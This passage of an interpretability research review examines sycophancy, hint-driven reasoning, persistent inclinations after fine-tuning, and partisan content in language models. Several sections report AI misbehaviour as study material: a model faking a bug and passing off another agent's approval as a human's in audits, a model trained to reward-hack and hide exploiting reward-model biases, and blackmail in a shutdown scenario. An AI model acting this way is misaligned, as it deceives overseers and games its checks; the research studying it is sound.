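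This account covers agreement about facts, but Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that the same weights support flattering feedback or excessive approval of a user's conduct. The "loving" vector, which made Claude Sonnet 4.5 more sycophantic, may have worked through a different mechanism.

### Internal mode and outward style

People agree out of warmth, to win favour or to avoid a quarrel, and they can use much the same words in each case. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) looked for these three modes of agreement in Gemma 2 9B. They gave the model 948 situations involving social pressure, using a neutral system prompt and three others that gave it a warm, an ingratiating or a conflict-avoiding persona. A classifier that read only the replies identified the condition 57.8 per cent of the time, whereas probes on the activations separated the modes perfectly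 from layer 14 onwards.

The separation may have been perfect only because the prompts described different personas and the activations reflected those descriptions. But when the prompts had no personas and only the situation differed, probes at layer 18 still reached 96.7 per cent. The modes were most distinct at layer 18, but removing their directions had its largest effects at layers 22 to 26, and the predicted words diverged only after about layer 23. This order resembles the gap between opinion and answer that Chen and colleagues found. However, removing the directions never had more than about 7 per cent of the effect of wiping out the whole layer, so the model's behaviour hardly depended on them.

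Under the neutral prompt, the model's activations at layer 18 were closest to the conflict-avoiding mode in 84.7 per cent of cases, while its text was most often closest to the ingratiating mode, in 54.2 per cent. Jain and colleagues conclude that the model is conflict-avoidant internally and ingratiating in its output. If they are right, trying to reduce sycophancy by discouraging flattery would treat only a symptom of the underlying conflict avoidance.

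A simpler explanation is that the conflict-avoiding prompt may have changed the activations least because it calls for the hedged, careful tone that assistants use anyway. The closest of three modes also need not be close. An automated judge rated the neutral replies at about 0.35 for sycophancy, compared with 0.79 to 0.99 for the personas. Distances between activations and distances between texts measure different things, so the two rankings could disagree without any hidden motive. Jain and colleagues treat the names of the modes as convenient labels, not as claims about what the model feels or wants.

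### Hints and planted evidence in written reasoning

Reasoning models may write dozens of sentences before they answer, so an outside suggestion can also influence that text early or late. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, studied this in the model DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B, using 40 questions on which a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)" raised the rate of a wrong answer by more than 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked one piece of reasoning in which the model reached the hinted answer without ever mentioning the hint.

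The researchers cut the model's reasoning off after each sentence, attached the reasoning up to that point to the same question without the hint, and had the model finish it 100 times. This method resembles activation patching, but it transplants sentences instead of activations. If the hinted answer becomes more common, the hint must be influencing the model through the written reasoning, because the question no longer contains the hint.

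The hinted answer usually became more common gradually, and no single sentence caused the increase. The bias was slight enough that the model, now without the hint, did not immediately backtrack. Across all the reasoning Macar and colleagues collected, the word "Wait", which such models often write when they begin to reconsider, appeared 30 per cent less often when there was a hint. They call this gradual bias nudged reasoning and contrast it with rationalisation, in which the model has already settled on an answer and writes reasoning only to justify it. They also point out that more than 80 per cent of hints fail to change a model's answer, which suggests that the reasoning still has some influence on the answer.

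The gradual rise is weaker evidence than the missing "Waits". Every transplanted piece of reasoning ended in the hinted answer, and an argument normally makes its conclusion more likely as it proceeds. The count of "Wait" compares reasoning with and without a hint, so it does isolate an effect of the hint.

In a related experiment with no suggestion, Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job applicants whose résumés were identical apart from the name and email address. Between applicants with names typical of Black women and those with names typical of white men, differences in the points the model raised in its reasoning statistically accounted for an average of 77.5 per cent of the difference in decisions. Here too, the name seems to affect the decision through many ordinary-looking remarks, such as that a candidate is overqualified.

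In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) added one sentence to each of 8,627 medical questions, either a fabricated clinical claim that supported a wrong option or a bare statement that the same option was correct. The bare statement misled the models more often. The model that Macar and colleagues had used chose the wrong option 73 per cent of the time after the bare statement and 63 per cent after the fabricated claim. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the figures were 49 and 21 per cent.

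A bare statement from an authority raised the rate at which GPT-5.4 chose the planted option by 71 percentage points, while one from a patient raised it by 4. This fits Shapira and colleagues' view that the weight a model gives a claim depends on the claim's source, even when that weight is wrong.

To find where in the reasoning the sentence had its influence, Linzmayer and Elhadad repeated the transplant test on 40 pieces of reasoning from the smaller model, 20 for each kind of sentence. All 40 ended in the planted answer without mentioning the sentence that had prompted it. The planted answer reached a probability of one half at a median of 35% of the way through the reasoning when the sentence gave fabricated evidence, and 72% when it was a bare statement.

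They acknowledge that they lacked a control of matched reasoning from questions with nothing planted. A model might commit to any answer late, whether or not someone has suggested one, and this could account for part of the 0.72. The difference between the two figures would still need explaining. A likely reason is that evidence, such as a false clinical finding, can affect how the model describes the case from the start, while a bare answer gives it nothing to write about until the conclusion.

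The transplant test also detects only influence that passes through the written text. The model can attend to the planted sentence at every step as it writes, so its activations might favour the planted answer from the first word without affecting the written reasoning until near the end. An effect that appears late in the text could therefore have started early inside the network.

### What decides between early and late influence

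Much of the disagreement comes from measurement. The table compares results for one model, Llama 3.1 8B, when a user names a wrong option.

| Study | Measurement | Where the opinion's influence shows |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Patching the last position of the prompt | From about layer 12 |
| Chen and colleagues | Logit lens | After layer 16 |
| Wang and colleagues | Logit lens | Turning point near layer 19 |
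| Wang and colleagues | Divergence of next-token predictions | Peak at layer 23 or 32, depending on the passage |

Methods that read a layer through the unembedding matrix, such as the logit lens, detect the influence late because they register it only once it appears as a preference for an answer. Patching detects it in earlier layers. A study that used only the logit lens could easily report an early influence as a late override.

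The kind of pressure also matters. Chen and colleagues used the same method for stated opinions and for "Are you sure?" and found largely different heads, some of which acted against the model's earlier answer. When Linzmayer and Elhadad held the model, question type and target answer fixed, fabricated evidence still showed up much earlier in the reasoning than a bare statement did. But Macar and colleagues describe a gradual effect in the same model from "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", which is also close to a bare statement. Their questions came from general exams rather than medicine, and they accepted weaker hints, so the kind of pressure probably isn't the whole explanation.

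Differences between models seem to affect the timing less. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma, the user's opinion entered the processing before the model retrieved an answer. Retrieval began just after layer 16 of 32 in Llama, layer 17 of 32 in Mistral and layer 27 of 42 in Gemma, between half and two thirds of the way through the network. The models differed more in how readily they switched to the user's opinion and in how many attention heads carried it. However, all three have fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the evidence on frontier models is behavioural.

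When a user plainly states an opinion, the evidence suggests that the opinion influences the model before the answer forms, rather than overriding the answer late. Neither study of Llama found that the correct answer built up and was then replaced by the user's. This finding again depends on the logit lens, which would miss a correct answer that the model held in some other form while agreeing with the user.

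## Unvoiced objections and inclinations that survive training

If any of a language model's traits work like self-control, researchers should be able to find an opposing inclination inside the model while it behaves well. The Jacobian lens can read more of the middle layers than the logit lens used in the sycophancy studies, and it sometimes lists words that conflict with what a model is writing.

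### Arguing for an option it had rejected

Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes on which reasonable people disagree, such as improving animal welfare or keeping food costs low. When the model had a clear preference, they asked again but prefilled the reply, writing its first words themselves so that it picked the other option. Right after the prefilled choice, the lens showed "BUT", in capitals, much more strongly than it did for the base model on the same text.

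This apparent objection hardly affected the reply. In 88 per cent of cases the model then argued for the option it had rejected. In 11 per cent it ended its turn, and in the one remaining case it backtracked only to say that it had no preferences.

Sonnet 4.5 can contradict a prefilled statement. When the researchers prefilled a factual error, such as the wrong capital city, or a cost-of-living campaigner's choice of higher food prices, the model corrected itself or stopped in nearly every case and argued for the wrong statement only 3 per cent of the time. Words such as "false" and "despite" also appeared in the lens for these errors, in both the base and post-trained models. A strong "BUT" appeared only when the post-trained model had to continue against its own preference.

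This looks like a contrary inclination with no effect on conduct, but it only loosely resembles self-control, because neither option was wrong and so the model was not resisting a temptation to behave badly. The "BUT" may also be weaker evidence of an inclination than it seems, since a fair argument for higher food prices might well include a "but". That can't be the whole explanation, because "BUT" was much weaker when the researchers prefilled the option the model preferred. A direct test would be to strengthen the "BUT" direction and see whether the model returns to its own preference.

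*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) suggests how a model could detect that a choice was not its own. Lindsey showed Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and prefilled an unrelated answer such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called the word an accident. But if Lindsey added the direction for "bread" to the model's activations before the prefilled word, it more often claimed the word as intentional and made up a reason for it. Adding the direction after the prefilled word did not have this effect. The model therefore seems to check what it said against what it had been preparing to say. A similar check could produce the "BUT", although Lindsey used a different model and task.

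The lens has also listed disapproving words while a model was behaving badly. In one of Anthropic's audits, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code and decided to invent one. The lens showed "panic" at the point where the model changed course, and "fake" before the model's text had mentioned any deception. In another audit, the model had a second agent approve its action and then treated this as approval from a human. The lens showed "fake" and "fraud" while the model wrote the message, and "unsafe" as it acted.

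Gurnee and colleagues connect these words with deceptive or norm-breaking intent. The words would fit equally well if the model had recognised that the act was wrong and done it anyway, like Aristotle's incontinent person. A list of single words cannot show whether the model was planning fraud or judging that something was fraud.

### Instructions not to think of something

Gurnee and colleagues tested a simpler conflict by asking Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence without thinking about a named concept. When the concept was the Golden Gate Bridge, the lens still showed "bridge", along with "damn". Across 40 concepts, both the post-trained model and its base model copied every sentence perfectly, but in nearly every trial the forbidden concept ranked among the lens's top five words at some point.

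Words beginning with "fail" also reached the top five in 93 per cent of trials with the post-trained model and 17 per cent with the base model. "Damn" did so in 82 and 30 per cent, respectively. Neither appeared in either model when the instruction was to think about the concept.

The researchers tentatively interpret this as a sign that the post-trained model monitors its own processing. They acknowledge that the instruction itself might have produced the words, whether or not the model failed to follow it. Comparing failed trials with successful ones would help test this, but this wording produced almost no successes. In other experiments, telling models to "ignore" a concept kept it out of the lens more often, so using "ignore" here could produce enough successes to compare.

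Lindsey asked nine Claude models to write a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", and measured across the layers how closely their activations aligned with the direction for that word. All nine represented it more strongly than other unrelated words. Most still represented it, though more weakly, when he told them not to think about it.

In the Claude 3 models, the word was still represented above baseline in the last layer, where it could affect what the model says next. In Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models Lindsey tested, it had faded to baseline by that layer. He compares the thought in the older models to a "motor impulse" and calls it "silent" in the newer ones.

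A network can therefore hold a concept in its middle layers without passing it on to the output. It would need this ability to keep a contrary inclination in check within a forward pass. But the thought may disappear because the last layers fill up with information about the next word, rather than because a filter removes it. The Claude 3 models also had to predict the next word, though, and their thoughts persisted. A thought about aquariums is also different from a temptation, especially when the model has been instructed to think it.

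### What fine-tuning leaves in place

These experiments test for conflict while a model is running. Other researchers have asked whether an old behaviour remains in the network after training replaces it with a new one.

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied small networks that they had built or trained to have known abilities. One network could count how often a letter appeared in a string. The researchers then trained it to count a different letter, using strings in which the two counts always differed by the same amount.

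Suppose the network can count a's, and every string in the new training data has two more b's than a's. The network can then give the right number of b's by counting the a's and adding 2:

$$\text{answer} = g(f(x)), \qquad f(x) = \text{number of a's}, \qquad g(n) = n + 2$$

Given a new string with three a's and four b's, the model answers 5. Jain, Kirk and colleagues call $g$ a wrapper, a small change on top of an old ability that otherwise stays the same. They could often locate the wrapper in a few weights or neurons, usually in the later half of the network, and removing those parts brought the old behaviour back. A simple probe could still recover the old answer from the activations, and a little more training on the old task quickly restored the old ability.

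A wrapper of this kind is close to output filtering, because the old answer still forms and a later step changes it. Jain, Kirk and colleagues warn that developers might unintentionally remove a safety wrapper by fine-tuning a model on something unrelated. Their results show that training can produce a late filter. However, the networks were very small, and in the counting task the researchers had chosen data that made a shortcut possible, so it is unclear whether training does the same in a chat assistant.

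In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) found a different arrangement when they studied abusive language in two ordinary language models, GPT-2 medium (an early OpenAI model) and Llama 2 7B. They found that some neurons, the pattern detectors in the feed-forward half of each layer, have vectors that raise the scores of insults and obscenities. They then trained both models with direct preference optimisation on about 24,600 pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. On prompts known to provoke abuse, GPT-2's average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

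The training left the toxic vectors and nearly all the other weights almost unchanged. In GPT-2, many tiny changes across the layers together shifted the residual stream so that the neurons that write these vectors responded less. In Llama 2, the training instead worked through gates that can turn a neuron off. When Lee and colleagues reactivated the toxic vectors, the models became abusive again. They conclude that the training bypasses the models' toxic abilities without removing them.

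Later authors often cite this as evidence that such training is superficial. It is superficial in that it is easy to undo, but it is not an output filter. A filter would leave the toxic neurons' effect as strong as before and cancel it afterwards. In the trained GPT-2, the neurons had a weaker effect to begin with, so the model was less inclined to produce an obscene word, though it still could.

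More recent work suggests that these neurons account for only a small part of the change. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, studied GPT-2 medium and three newer models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They patched the toxic neurons' post-training activity levels into the models as they were before training. This reproduced between 2.5 and 24 per cent of the full reduction in toxicity.

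The rest came from slight shifts in neurons throughout the network. A little over half of all neurons came to push less towards toxicity and the others more, which reduced toxicity overall. In two models, patching in only the neurons that pushed less lowered toxicity further than the training itself had, and in the other two it lowered toxicity almost as far. The shifts were negligible in roughly the first ten layers and largest near the end, though Yang and colleagues note that this may be partly because they measured toxicity with a probe from the last layer.

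They describe the models' harmful abilities as "thinly masked" and suggest that a small disruption anywhere could bring them back. This is a prediction, since their experiments did not test small disruptions in many places. A change spread so widely doesn't resemble a single late filter, but it doesn't show that the trained models read the prompts differently either.

### Partisan language before and after post-training

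Political opinion is a useful test case because base models readily write partisan text and chat assistants usually avoid it. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to find out what post-training does to partisan content.

The comparison relied on a probe from an earlier paper, Tam's *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026). Tam recorded the post-trained model's activations on an existing collection of 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress and trained the probe to tell Republican authors from Democratic ones. The probe worked well from about layer 14 of 32 on. Its weights at layer 18 define a direction, and an activation's partisan score is its dot product with that direction, where positive means Republican.

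For *The Neutral Mask*, Tam gave both models 84 unfinished sentences. Many were political, such as "Abortion access in America should be", and others were about history, science or everyday matters such as cooking a steak. The base model usually took a side on political topics. It completed "Donald Trump's presidency was" with "a disaster for the environment", and wrote about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, in the foundation's own voice. The post-trained model described the topic neutrally or listed several points of view.

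Tam also used a sparse autoencoder to split the layer 18 activations into features. Five of the features that best separated the parties were clearly about political content, such as attacks on President Biden or advocacy on abortion and guns.

| At layer 18, over 84 prompts | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest and highest partisan score | −0.500 and 1.253 | −0.011 and 0.388 |
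| Width of the range | 1.753 | 0.399 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.07 |
| Five policy features | Active on some prompts | Inactive on every prompt |
| Different features active in total | 706 | 244 |

The post-trained model's scores clustered around 0.169, on the Republican side, although its text did not lean that way. Tam traces about two thirds of this offset to a constant in the autoencoder, which reflects the average congressional tweet. One feature, which responds to formal, numbered prose, accounted for most of what the individual features contributed. Republican tweets in the collection used that format more often, and post-training had taught the model to write in it.

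Tam then steered both models on 12 prompts by adding one feature at a time at layer 18 as they generated text. Two features concerned policy and three concerned style. With the anti-Biden feature at full strength, the base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke", whereas the post-trained model still described what the programmes are designed to do. Some other examples are less informative. With a progressive feature added, the base model called abortion access "a right, not a privilege", but it had written the same words without steering.

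Tam concludes from these results that post-training leaves the partisan structure in place but cuts the causal path from it to the text. If Tam is right, the model is neutral only in its output, and anything that gets around the cut could make that output partisan again.

### Whether the mask is a late filter

The two models already differ a great deal at layer 18, with 14 layers still to run. If the mask were purely a late filter, they should look much alike at that point. The five policy features are inactive in the post-trained model by then, so later layers have nothing from those features to block. This timing suggests that the trait acts earlier in the model's processing.

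The steering tests suggest that something later in the processing also affects the output, because the post-trained model stayed neutral even after Tam inserted partisan content. At face value, the results resemble the third toy model, in which training has changed the plan and a later step also filters the output, but both parts of this interpretation have problems.

The base model's scores are hard to interpret because Tam trained the probe only on the post-trained model. Tam acknowledges this and warns against treating the base scores as a measure of partisanship. Republican tweets averaged 0.080, with a standard deviation of 0.097, so the base model's score of 1.253 for the Heritage Foundation prompt is about 12 standard deviations above the average Republican tweet. The base model's activations probably vary along the probe's direction for reasons unrelated to party. The autoencoder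 also learned its features from the post-trained model, and in the base model one supposedly political feature responded to prompts about healthy breakfasts and buying a car. A probe trained on the base model would show whether post-training narrowed the range.

The format of the prompts may also matter. The base model continued Tam's sentences, whereas the post-trained model began a new reply. If Tam put the usual chat markers around the post-trained model's prompts and measured the last token, every reading came from the same marker, which alone could narrow the range of scores and reduce the number of active features. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent different things at the end of a request and at the final marker, so a fair comparison would measure both models at the last word of the unfinished sentence.

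The evidence that post-training cut a causal path is also weaker than it appears. Tam notes that steering shifted the partisan score equally in both models, and infers that the post-trained model's representation still moves while its text does not. But adding a feature $d$ to an activation $h$ with strength $\alpha$ must change its score along the partisan direction $w$ by the same amount in any model:

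$$(h + \alpha d) \cdot w = h \cdot w + \alpha\,(d \cdot w)$$

The last term depends only on the feature and the direction, so the equal shifts tell us nothing about how either model works.

*The Amplifying Mirror* provides more direct evidence that post-training does not completely cut the path from layer 18 to partisan text. Tam pushed the post-trained model's activations along the whole partisan direction at that layer. Pushed one way, the model completed "Medicare for All would" by saying that everyone would have insurance. Pushed the other way, it called the policy "a nightmare for taxpayers". The effect was uneven, since both pushes produced arguments against repealing Obamacare.

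The single features may have been too weak to act through that path. At the highest strength, a policy feature moved the partisan score by at most 1.46, compared with 12 for the whole direction. Prompt format could also explain part of the difference, because the post-trained model continued the sentences as a base model would in the earlier study.

The two papers show that post-trained Llama 3.1 still represents the difference between the parties and can write partisan text when someone pushes it hard enough. They don't show that it is inclined to write partisan text and suppresses that inclination when it answers an ordinary question. The policy features didn't activate, which suggests that it has no such inclination to suppress, unless the prompt format kept them inactive.

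### Deception-related words after safety training

Safety training can also follow training that has made a model worse. MacDiarmid and colleagues produced such a model by teaching it to reward-hack, or score well on a task without doing what the task was meant to require. Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens to four checkpoints (saved versions) from different stages of training.

They used 40 ordinary programming requests and counted how often words such as "fake", "trick", "fraud" and "secretly" appeared among the lens's top ten. The table shows the results when they prefilled the reply with "I".

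| Checkpoint | Training it had received | Deception-related words |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Ordinary supervised training | Almost none |
| After documents | Fine-tuning on invented documents that describe reward hacks | Already common |
| After coding practice | Reinforcement learning on programming tasks, where it learned to hack | Most common |
| After safety training | Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Less common, but still present |

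One request was for a function that checks whether a credit card number is valid, and it mentioned no tests that the model could cheat on. The lens listed words such as "code" and "request" in the baseline model, and words such as "fake", "secretly" and "deliberately" in the other three checkpoints.

Safety training therefore weakened this content without removing it. After safety training, the model behaved well in chat-like evaluations but still misbehaved when it worked on programming tasks as an agent. The deception-related words also persisted in programming, so they may reflect a fault that training never corrected rather than an inclination that the model now keeps in check. On requests unrelated to programming, the lens found no such words at any checkpoint, so the good behaviour in chat evaluations is not evidence that safety training removed them there.

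The second checkpoint is the most puzzling. It had been trained on documents about reward hacks, but reinforcement learning had not yet rewarded it for using them. Training on the documents was enough to make the words common, which suggests that they reflect information the model learned. But that information alone does not seem to explain why the model would represent "secretly" when writing a simple function for a user. The words were also strongest after "I", and Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may have come to associate deception with itself. The documents could have given it an inclination as well as information.

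The lens showed similar content in a second model, which Marks and colleagues had trained to believe that the reward models used in its training favour certain features, such as chocolate in recipes, and to exploit these biases while hiding that it was doing so. The lens listed "reward" and "bias" on all kinds of prompts, even "What is 17 times 23?". No bias could help with that question, so the words cannot show how strongly the model is inclined to exploit one at that moment.

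### Knowing about a vice and being inclined to it

A fraud investigator may know more about fraud than most criminals do without wanting to commit it. Honesty requires some knowledge of deception, because people have to recognise what would mislead others in order to avoid it. A language model is trained on countless descriptions of lies, insults and crimes, and later training probably does not erase everything it learned from them. McDowell's courageous soldier also knows that he may die, but is not tempted to run.

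This reply weakens much of the evidence for surviving inclinations. The toxic vectors in GPT-2 and the partisan direction in Llama show that the models can still produce abuse and propaganda, but not that they are inclined to. When a little training revives an old behaviour, that is also evidence of ability. Someone who quickly relearns French has kept much of the language, but she may not have wanted to speak it. The wrappers are closer to a surviving inclination, because those networks still computed the old answer each time before changing it.

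The reply also works better for some vices than for others. Producing abusive language is itself misconduct, so anything that raises the score of an insult while the model is responding is already a slight inclination to misbehave. But the lens direction for "fraud" makes a model more likely to say the word, which isn't itself fraud and which an honest model might do to warn someone.

Researchers could separate knowledge from inclination by removing the deception-related directions from the reward-hacking model and giving it programming tasks. If it then cheated more, those directions must have been helping to restrain it. In a similar experiment, removing Sonnet 4.5's early representation of France made it more likely to say "France" when it was supposed to name another country.

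If the model cheated less, the result would be harder to interpret, because it might have lost the knowledge of how to cheat as well as, or instead of, the inclination. The researchers would need to check whether it could still write a reward hack when openly asked for one. If it could, that would suggest it had lost only the inclination. They should ask for working code, because removing the directions for words like "fake" might make an explanation harder to phrase without affecting its knowledge of how to cheat.

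Another approach would be to run the same task many times and pause each run before the model has cheated or done the work honestly. General knowledge about cheating should be about equally present in all the runs, but an inclination to cheat should be stronger in the runs that end in cheating. Kortukov and colleagues have used repeated runs to estimate how likely a behaviour is at each point in a response. Their method could show whether deception-related content predicts cheating better than the prompt alone does.

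Disabling whatever holds the inclination back would give the most direct evidence of self-control. In the blackmail scenario, Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail only after researchers removed the words for fakeness and testing. The model may already have had a plan, which the removal allowed it to act on. But the removal also changed how the model interpreted the emails, so the plan may have formed only because the shutdown now seemed real. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to measure how strongly the intact model leans towards blackmail before it declines, then disable a later step without changing how it interprets the situation.

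Researchers would also need a comparison model with the same knowledge but no inclination to cheat. They could train two copies of a model on documents containing the same facts about reward hacks. One copy's documents would describe AI systems that use the hacks, and the other's would describe systems that recognise them and refuse. Suppose the lens listed "fake" and "secretly" equally often in both copies, but only the first copy cheated once its restraints were disabled. Those words would then be a sign of knowledge, and researchers would need other evidence of the inclination.
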